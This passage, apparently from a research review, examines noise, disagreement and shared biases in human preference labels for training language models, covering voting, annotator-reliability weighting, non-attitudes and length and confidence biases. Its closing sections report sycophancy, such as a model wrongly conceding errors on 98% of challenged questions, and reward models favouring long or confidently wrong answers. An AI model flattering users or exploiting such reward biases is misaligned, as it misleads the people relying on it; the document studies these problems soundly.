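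The match is encouraging, but other assumptions fit nearly as well. Some pairs of summaries were much harder than others, and the prediction depends on how difficulty varies between pairs.

| Assumption, with 72% agreement overall | Predicted agreement between three votes and a researcher |
|---|---|
| All pairs are equally hard | 78% |
| People agree 90% of the time on half the pairs and 54% on the rest | 75% |
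| Everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 72% |

The last assumption looks wrong, since voting did help. But the other agreement figures in the paper have margins of two to four points, so we can't use the 77% figure to choose between the first two.

The match also does not show that 83% of the labels were correct, since a bias shared by annotators and researchers could produce the same agreement. The numbers would be the same if nobody made mistakes and 83% of people preferred the same summary in each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that RLHF normally relies on the assumption that combining answers recovers a true preference, and the arithmetic here relies on it too.

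Discussion raised agreement far more than voting did. Researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time on one set of comparisons, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some presumably noticed mistakes, while others may just have given in.

### Why most projects bought one label

Stiennon and colleagues knew that voting gave them more reliable labels, but they usually collected one label per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible. Their training data had already taken thousands of hours of annotators' time. If the simple calculation holds, they could use three labels to get either one comparison with a 92% chance of being labeled correctly, or three comparisons of which about 2.5 would be labeled correctly.

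Leaving out low-confidence answers or annotators with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model, which also supports this choice. The weights explain why filtering didn't help. A label that is right 65% of the time has a weight of 0.62, about a third of the weight of one that is right 85% of the time, so it should count for less but still be included.

The evidence on the amount of data is harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. Collecting three labels per comparison for the same money would have left them with a third as many comparisons and, at that rate, lost about 1.7 points. Single labels were the better choice only if cleaner labels would have gained less than that, which the team did not test. Slow improvement from new items was one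 of the conditions that favoured repeated labelling in Sheng's experiments, although the labels there were right only 60% of the time. Doubling the size of the reward model added 1.8 points, so a developer with spare computing power might have done better to train a larger model than to buy more labels of either kind.

Repeated labels are easier to justify for the test set. If single labels are right 83% of the time, a perfect reward model will appear to be only 83% accurate. Against a majority of three it would score 92%, and against a majority of five, 96%. Label noise also shrinks the measured difference between models. Two reward models with true accuracies of 80% and 85% would score about 70% and 73% against single labels, but 78% and 82% against a majority of five. A larger test set can make the smaller gap detectable, but single labels would still understate the accuracy of both models.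 Stiennon and colleagues instead chose between reward models using labels in which the annotators had expressed more confidence.

### Noisy labels in newer training methods

Other researchers think wrong labels do much more damage than these results suggest. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Yang Gao and colleagues for the claims that often 20% to 40% of the pairs in preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent, and that ten more percentage points of noise can cut a trained model's win rate by tens of points. The first figure is less alarming if it includes ordinary disagreement, since OpenAI's carefully trained annotators disagreed with each other on 28% of comparisons.

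Cao and colleagues responded by bringing the crowd version of Bradley–Terry into the training of language models. Their method estimates how likely each label is to be correct from two things, the annotator's reliability (η) and the probability (P) that the model being trained gives to the annotator's choice:

chance that the label is correct = Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives the answer an annotator chose only a 20% chance of being better. If the annotator's reliability is 0.9, the label still has a 69% chance of being correct, and training mostly follows it. If the reliability is 0.6, the chance falls to 27%, and training mostly pushes towards the answer the annotator rejected. After each batch of data, the method updates both the model and its estimates of the annotators' reliabilities.

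This method works with one label per comparison because the model's prediction serves as a second vote. Relying on that prediction is also the method's main danger. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. An annotator who keeps noticing a fault that the model doesn't detect would gradually lose influence.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, followed Dawid and Skene more closely. They first combined several people's answers to each comparison and estimated each person's error rate. During training, they gave more weight to comparisons on which the reliable annotators agreed. Both teams used MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 annotators, and trained the same small model, Llama 3 8B, directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The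 table shows the share of answers that an automated judge preferred to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

| Team | Treatment of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Standard | 36.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Weighted by the estimated chance of being correct | 41.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | Standard | 35.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Least confident answers removed | 36.1% |
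| Huang and colleagues | Weighted by agreement only | 35.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Combined using annotators' error rates | 37.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Both error rates and agreement weights | 38.3% |

The results favour estimating who is reliable over simply removing doubtful answers. Removing them slightly lowered the win rate without the length adjustment but raised the score on a second test, a mixed result roughly in line with what Stiennon and colleagues had found. Yet Huang's method also discards data. It classified 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and left all the ties out of training. Removing comparisons may be less harmful when several people's answers show which ones are unclear, information that a project with single labels doesn't have.

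It is less certain that the gains came from knowledge of individual annotators. Cao and colleagues also tested their method on data that did not identify annotators, by treating all the labels as one person's work. With another small model, Mistral 7B, the win rate rose by 7.0 points on that data but by only 3.0 points on MultiPref, which does identify annotators. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ, but allowing for unreliable labels can evidently help even without information about who gave them. The 7.0-point gain also depended on a well-chosen starting value for label reliability. The win rate was 28.5% with standard training, 35.5% with a starting value of 90%, and about 31% with three other starting values.

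Huang and colleagues' second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify annotators either, so they treated all the answers listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. The win rate still rose in most tests. The positions differed in their scoring habits, but these results can't show that the method had found reliable people. On MultiPref, the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had mostly labelled very few items, so their scores reflected a lack of data more than bad work.

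*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) criticises models that assign each annotator the same reliability in every context. A lawyer may be an excellent judge of an answer about eviction and a mediocre judge of a poem, and a single number would not capture this difference even if it were estimated perfectly. With enough labels, a developer could estimate reliability separately for each subject, but most annotators will not have judged enough comparisons in each.

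Both teams started with a dataset in which several people had judged each comparison, and showed that they could make better use of those labels. Neither compared the result with a dataset of the same cost that had one label on each of several times as many comparisons, so they did not answer the budget question that Sheng and colleagues had posed. Such a test is difficult with public data because, as Huang and colleagues note, very few preference datasets include more than one person's answer to the same comparison.

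## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Collecting several answers to the same comparison shows that people disagree, but not why. Suppose six of ten annotators choose the short explanation of floating ice and four choose the longer one about density. One of the four may have clicked the wrong button. Another may have thought the task was to pick the explanation with more science. A third may like thorough answers, and the fourth may have found both equally good and picked one because the form required a choice.

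| Cause | What a second look would show | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person corrects the answer | Checks, or more labels |
| An unclear question | People's reasons address different questions | Rewrite or split the question |
| Different values or taste | Each person gives the same answer again and can defend it | Keep both answers, then decide openly whose should count |
| No opinion | The person's answer changes for no reason | Offer "no preference", and give the answer little or no weight |

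A majority vote overrules all four people in the same way, and Dawid and Skene's method also lowers its estimate of their accuracy.

### Research that kept the disagreement

In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the idea that every item has one correct label and that disagreement signals bad work. They had asked crowdworkers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a medical sentence expressed between two terms. They kept the counts for every option instead of taking a vote, and looked at where people disagreed. A worker who differs from the others on most sentences is probably careless. If many workers disagree about one sentence, it is probably ambiguous, and if they keep mixing up the same two options, the options probably overlap. This method works without known answers, but it can't tell a careless worker from a careful one with unusual opinions, which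 is a much bigger problem when workers are judging preferences than when they are labeling medical sentences.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement goes away with more data. People used a slider to rate how likely one sentence was to be true, given another. For example, they might rate how likely it was that someone who swatted a fly did so forcefully. About 50 people answered each of roughly 500 questions. If they all shared an opinion but placed the slider imprecisely, their answers to a question would form a single hump. For about a fifth of the questions, a curve with more than one hump fitted better. The average of such answers can be a rating that hardly anyone gave. Disagreement also persisted when people saw more of the surrounding text, so missing context did not fully explain it.

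Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, used disagreement to find out what a requester had forgotten to define. Suppose a requester wants pictures of cats but hasn't said whether cartoon cats count. Revolt handles this in four steps:

1. Several workers label each picture independently. If they all agree, the label stands.
2. If they disagree, each worker writes a short reason.
3. Workers read each other's reasons and sort the disputed pictures into groups, such as "cartoon cats".
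4. The requester decides which groups count as cats.

Revolt produced high-quality labels without written guidelines, but cost more than ordinary labelling. Requesters could recover some of that cost because they could later change how they classified ambiguous items, such as cartoon cats, without collecting new labels. Chang and colleagues point out that the usual remedies, such as screening workers, don't help with unclear guidelines and can lead requesters to reject honest work.

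Few annotation projects give workers this much influence. In *From Noise to Nuance*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 101 papers on subjective annotation with qualitative research, where researchers revise their categories as they read. In annotation, the labels rarely change once work starts, and a worker who finds that none fits can often only mark "unsure". Wan and colleagues recommend letting annotators add their own labels and asking them for reasons.

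### What discussion can settle

In the 2018 CSCW paper *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Mike Schaekermann and colleagues studied when discussion resolves a disagreement. Crowdworkers did one fairly objective task, identifying relations stated in a text, and one subjective task, detecting sarcasm. Discussion made answers more accurate. Whether a group settled a case depended on how much its members initially disagreed and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

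OpenAI researchers agreed on about 95% of summary comparisons after discussing them. They may have corrected slips, settled on a meaning of "better", or given in to a more confident colleague. One way to find out would be to give them new comparisons to judge alone. Their agreement should be higher than it was before the discussion if they had settled on a meaning, but about the same if they had only corrected slips or given in.

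### Choosing a jury

When people still disagree after the question is clear, someone has to decide whose answer counts. *Jury Learning* (2022), by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, makes this an explicit choice. The developer trains a model to predict how each individual annotator would label a new item, such as an online comment that may be toxic, and then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women. The system draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts each one's answer and takes the jury's overall verdict. It repeats this with many juries to reduce the effect of chance. When moderators of online communities chose the juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

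The model only predicts the jurors' votes, though, and the real annotators never see the new comment. The method also needs many labels from each annotator and a record of who gave each one, which preference datasets often lack. If an annotator has no stable opinion about a kind of comment, the model has nothing to predict.

### How preference training removes disagreement

Most preference projects collect one answer per comparison, so nobody can see whether other people would have disagreed. The reward model then gives each response a single score, which hides any disagreement left in the data. A 60–40 split in favour of response A raises A's score by the same amount whether everyone slightly prefers A or two groups strongly prefer opposite responses.

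The InstructGPT team wrote in 2022 that having several people label an example could reveal where a single model was unlikely to suit everyone, and that "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable". For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested giving more weight to annotators from that group. They still collected only one label for most comparisons, to save money.

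*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used individual annotators' judgments from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

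The researchers then read samples of these pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one. The table shows the main causes unrelated to refusals.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
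| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One pair of answers, 53 and 356 words long, addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator mistakes. The table makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text. They did not ask the annotators for their reasons or have them judge the same pair again, and an annotator who picked the long answer about necklaces might pick the short one on another day.

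The effect on reward models is clearer. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, and it scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite answers as when they agreed on a winner. The average difference was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

### What a single score hides

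Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, define "hidden context" as anything that affects a person's choice but is unavailable to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

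Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 3.2 points, yet answers that include the information lose 80% of comparisons. Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

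The reward model can also rank an answer above one that most annotators prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B higher. This might be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but few developers would say they had chosen it. The rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because A's supporters could help A by ranking B last.

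### Reward models that predict a spread

One alternative is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, it predicts an average μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If A's average is one point higher and both spreads are 0.5, about 92% of people should prefer A. If both spreads are 2, only about 64% should. A developer can then treat the second pair as divisive.

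Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on Anthropic's data, in which some comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They gave the reward models pairs of replies to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each reply by the low end of its predicted range of scores, preferred it 13.4% of the time. This version was 66.2% accurate in judging helpfulness, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. But the annotators answered two different questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for differences in values. If a developer knows which question each person answered, it can train two reward models instead.

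Zhang and colleagues tried a similar approach on real disagreement. Given one strongly disputed pair and one agreed pair, their new reward models identified the disputed one 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard models did slightly worse than guessing. The best-performing version for MultiPref was as accurate as a standard model at predicting which answer people preferred. A model that is right 65% of the time can help a team choose pairs for a second look, but it can't replace asking several people.

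### Asking a wider range of people

Predicting a range of opinions is of limited use if the annotators are all alike. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose their own topics, and the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversies. They rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Participants received no guidelines on what made an answer good.

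Before these conversations, most participants said that an AI model should be factual and helpful. Their answers on whether it should reflect their values averaged 54 out of 100 and varied widely. These stated preferences only weakly matched their later ratings. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and that everyone in it speaks English. Because participants wrote their own prompts, PRISM shows more about what different people ask than about how they judge the same answer.

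By contrast, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline prompts. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men and more educated or liberal participants gave lower ones. But such traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27.3% in a separate analysis. A developer who balances annotators by demographic group will therefore capture only a small part of their disagreement.

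Li and colleagues adapted models to individual people, and the adapted models predicted those people's ratings better. This would not have worked if everyone had answered at random. But it doesn't prove that people had settled opinions about each prompt, because some of the gain could come from learning that one person rates everything highly.

Another way to preserve disagreement is to let people accept more than one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged the answers to each of the 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers, so picking one winner would have discarded an answer that most of its judges accepted.

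That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The researchers' examples are more convincing. Someone asked when Malaysia became independent may reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. This disagreement may reflect an unclear question as much as a difference in values, and a good answer could give both dates.

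### Answers without an opinion behind them

A real difference of opinion and a lack of opinion can produce the same split in votes. Suppose annotators split 60–40 on two comparisons. On the first, 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B. On the second, nobody has a view, and each person has a 60% chance of picking A, perhaps because it comes first. If the same people answer again, everyone repeats their choice on the first comparison, but only 52% do on the second (0.6² + 0.4²).

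Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s. Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question much later. An answer from someone who has no opinion on the question is called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should look for non-attitudes in preference data before they discuss how to combine people's preferences. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot, which still carry some information. Someone who picks A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for it that a developer can reasonably train on.

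To look for unstable answers in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of ratings that the same person had given after nearly identical prompts. They identified these prompts with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, using a threshold of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. They counted two ratings as conflicting if they were at least 15 points apart. For the median participant, 56.4% of pairs conflicted.

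This number is much less alarming than it sounds, because it includes pairs with matching prompts but different answers. Someone who likes one answer and dislikes another should score them differently. The same table in the paper lists 136 conflicts among 683 pairs for all participants combined, or 19.9%, and the answers were the same in 65 of the 136. The 56.4% seems to come from a larger set of about 44,000 pairs described in an appendix, 55% of which conflict. PRISM's 8,011 conversations, with up to four answers to each opening prompt, would produce up to about 48,000 pairs of different answers to the same prompt. If those make up most of the larger set, most of the "conflicts" are people scoring different answers differently, as the researchers had asked them to do.

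Ghafouri and colleagues also classified by hand the 44 conflicts in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Misreading or confusion | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
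| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases show that people sometimes score identical answers very differently, but the reasons are less certain. The researchers labeled cases "no opinion" partly because they couldn't imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges got that label. They looked only at conflicts, so they can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

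Some of the 44 cases may not come from separate occasions. After the opening prompt, PRISM showed two answers from the same model at each turn, and with a short prompt the two could easily be identical. In four of the published examples, one score is exactly 50. Participants couldn't see the numbers, so some may have left a slider in the middle by mistake.

PluriHarms provides cleaner evidence of unstable ratings, because differences between AI answers can't explain the gaps. Its participants never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of related prompts. One researcher judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a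 reworded request for much the same thing. Three pairs are very few, however, and their equivalence rests on one researcher's judgment.

### Did inconsistent people change the verdicts?

The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For each person and subject, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

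inconsistency = variance of ratings within the subject / average variance in random sets of that person's ratings

The researchers split the annotators at the median by consistency, repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The reported 18.6% looks like the sum of the two, although a developer would apply only one of the filters. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some verdicts, so the 17 should be compared with that number instead of with zero.

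The measure is also doubtful. Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and serious prompts. Someone who rates a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 gets a high inconsistency score, while someone who rates both 85 gets a low one. The first person may be better at telling mild requests from serious ones. This could explain why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that difference as a sign that inconsistency makes people more permissive.

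Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that a better statistical model of errors could handle unstable answers. They say the causes need different treatment, since a developer should discard a non-attitude but fix a confusing question. They are right, though a model that used repeated answers could help distinguish the causes. They also respond to the objection that errors average out in large datasets, saying that some errors lean in one direction. The reactor prompts are better evidence of this than the flipped verdicts, because the second wording received an average rating 15 points lower, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that gap.

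A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that conflicts also occur among people who pass attention checks, and that the conflicts vary with the content. But someone can pass a check and lose concentration ten minutes later, and attention is especially likely to lapse on greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that human preferences may matter less as developers find other ways to train models, but note that safety training still depends on those preferences.

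Their answer to the objection about cost is the most useful. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats would give developers much better evidence than either dataset can, because neither was designed to separate mistakes from real disagreement.

### When a developer wants one standard

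A developer doesn't have to represent every opinion. If a company has decided that its model must not explain how to disable a reactor's safety systems, it wants annotators to apply that rule, which they can do correctly even if they privately disagree with it. In 2022 Paul Röttger, who later co-wrote PRISM, and colleagues distinguished prescriptive annotation, in which people apply the requester's standard, from descriptive annotation, in which they give their own views. In a prescriptive project, conflicting labels mean that someone has made a mistake or that the policy is unclear.

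A written policy has several advantages. Outsiders can read it and object to it, which is hard to do with the averaged tastes of 40 contractors. It stays the same when a vendor hires different people. It can also protect a minority that would lose every vote, such as the students who need the Pell Grant.

A developer that applies its own standard can disclose this, as the InstructGPT team did when it wrote that its model reflected the researchers' preferences as well as the annotators'. But a policy for dangerous requests is little help in deciding how long an answer about necklaces should be. For questions like that, the developer could let users choose, or train the model to adapt to them.

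Even developers who want a single policy may need to know where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, or to refuse if any user thinks it should. The second rule is very sensitive to annotators' mistakes. If each annotator wrongly objects to a harmless request 5% of the time, a panel of four will block it 19% of the time, and a panel of 100 will block it almost always.

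## Errors that most annotators share

When most annotators make the same mistake, their agreement makes the item look settled, so nobody goes back to it. Disagreement would at least have shown the developer that the item needed a second look.

### Why more votes can make labels worse

For the tenant's question about the deadline for appealing against an eviction, each annotator might have a 60% chance of preferring the wrong answer if it sounds confident and the right one sounds hesitant. The majority would then prefer the wrong answer 65% of the time with three annotators, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

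Most datasets mix ordinary items with misleading ones. In an invented example, single annotators are right 90% of the time on the ordinary items, which make up four-fifths of the dataset, and 40% of the time on the misleading ones.

| Votes per item | Ordinary items labelled correctly | Misleading items labelled correctly | All items labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 85% |
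| 5 | 99% | 32% | 86% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 25% | 85% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

A requester who knew only that single labels were right 80% of the time would expect the majority of 11 votes to be right 99% of the time. Here the majority is right 85% of the time, and almost all the remaining errors favour confident answers, so a reward model can learn to favour them too.

Agreement checks also miss errors that most annotators share. If an item has two possible answers and 90% of annotators get it wrong, two of them agree 82% of the time, the same as when 90% get it right. Gold questions catch the error only if whoever set the answers didn't make it too.

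### Biases planted in a crowd-work task

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) caused such errors on purpose. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic, and Eickhoff compared their labels with those of experts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One form showed only the document's title and text, while four others each added something that could mislead people.

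| Change to the form | Expected mistake | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None in particular | 79% |
| Extra details, some marked "unknown" | Rejecting documents with missing details | 70% |
| A first verdict based on those details alone | Sticking to the first verdict | 63% |
| Earlier workers' votes shown | Following the majority | 69% |
| Three documents to rank, including a weaker version of one of the others | Favouring the better of the two similar documents | 71% |

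The extra details were nearly useless, and one was a random number called the "k-Index". Yet in a preliminary test, workers called 59% of documents relevant when the details were complete and 44% when they were missing.

Eickhoff collected three labels per document with each form. A majority vote over the labels from all four altered forms was right 69% of the time, even though it used four times as many labels as the plain form. If errors had been independent across the four forms, a vote with just one label from each would have been right about 76% of the time. Part of the shortfall is because some documents are hard for everyone, but the plain form did better on the same documents.

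The errors also carried over to systems trained on the labels. In all three document collections, a search program trained on labels from the "first verdict" form ranked documents worse than a standard formula that needs no labels.

That result is a reason to test a step in OpenAI's 2020 summary project, where annotators wrote down what a summary meant before they read the post. The danger is probably smaller there, because they were interpreting a summary instead of judging it from useless details. But an annotator who has committed to an interpretation may still defend it when they read the post.

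### A checklist for requesters

*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of finding into 12 questions for requesters, adapted from a list for business decisions. They include whether how much workers like an item could sway them and whether irrelevant information could influence them. CSCW researchers took up the list that year, and it appears in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), from a meeting about biases in crowdsourced data.

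Draws and colleagues tried the checklist on a task in which workers judged what position web pages took on questions such as whether zoos should exist. In a pilot, agreement was poor (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21). Workers' ratings leaned slightly towards their own opinions (correlation of 0.27) and towards the first rating they had given (0.31). The researchers then kept only pages with a clear position and accepted only workers with Masters status and approval rates above 98%. Alpha rose to 0.79 and both correlations disappeared.

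This shows that the checklist can help a requester find a problem, but it is weak evidence about how to fix one, because the researchers changed the pages, the workers and the range of topics together, and people naturally agree more about pages with a clear position. A preference project also can't drop every unclear comparison, because close comparisons make up much of its data.

Draws and colleagues also reviewed 27 papers from the HCOMP conferences of 2018 to 2020. Only eight had even partly considered such biases. In 93% of the papers, the reviewers could not rule out that eye-catching but irrelevant information had influenced workers. A question that flags nearly every task is a useful reminder, but requesters can't use it to identify which bias is large enough to matter.

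### Length

For preference data, researchers have measured the effect of length in most detail. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred them (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. Shortening edits may have been weaker improvements on average, which would explain why people also preferred them less often. But the rate fell by about 8 points for people and 20 for the reward model, so the model had amplified whatever leaning it learned from them.

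To reduce this problem, the team had limited the human-written summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The trained model still learned to write longer summaries. When the team adjusted for length, the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones fell by roughly five percentage points, to about 65%. Length therefore accounted for some of the improvement but not most of it.

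In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much stronger effect with the public WebGPT comparisons. Annotators had preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, less than the 60% in the invented example used earlier to show how padding can arise. Yet training on these comparisons raised the average length of a small model's answers from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the total gain in reward remained.

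The 2% figure is rough because the trained model wrote few answers as short as the original's. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the share was 15%. On two other datasets, it was 27% and 53% with standard training, but those preferences came from automatic rules and website votes instead of paid annotators.

Singhal and colleagues also found that most comparisons were hard for the reward models to predict, and the models' confidence on them stayed low during training. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed response length. A weak tendency in the data can therefore dominate a reward model if it is the easiest pattern to learn.

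### A confident tone

Longer answers sometimes deserve to win because they contain more information, but preferring an answer because it hides its mistakes well is harder to defend. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models answer the same kinds of request, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers on Prolific then marked factual errors in the answers and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

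| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. Crowdworkers and researchers ranked the tones in opposite orders by how many errors they found. The researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so chance could explain the differences within their column, but not the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

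The usual checks had not revealed the problem. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong question, and crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also agreed well with one another, even on factual errors.

More confident answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because good answers tend to sound more confident, but a reward model trained on these scores would learn to reward a confident tone either way.

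### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines sycophancy, which is seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Some assistants of the time were very sycophantic. When users replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

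To see whether annotators had encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then predicted from these comparisons which reply the annotator had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

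In this dataset the annotator was the user, so a reply that agreed with the user flattered the person judging it. Two annotators may both like being agreed with but hold different opinions, so a second annotator who did not write the prompt might notice flattery that its author missed, which is less likely with the length bias. Sharma and colleagues did not test this, and a second annotator would not help with mistaken beliefs that most people share.

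More recent measurements suggest a weaker and less uniform effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined Anthropic's data, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred replies were slightly more validating in four datasets.

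These results make it unlikely that preference data always trains models to flatter. Training could still amplify a small leaning toward flattery, as the WebGPT comparisons show for length. The outcome depends largely on whether the reward model learns when agreement is appropriate or just learns to reward it.

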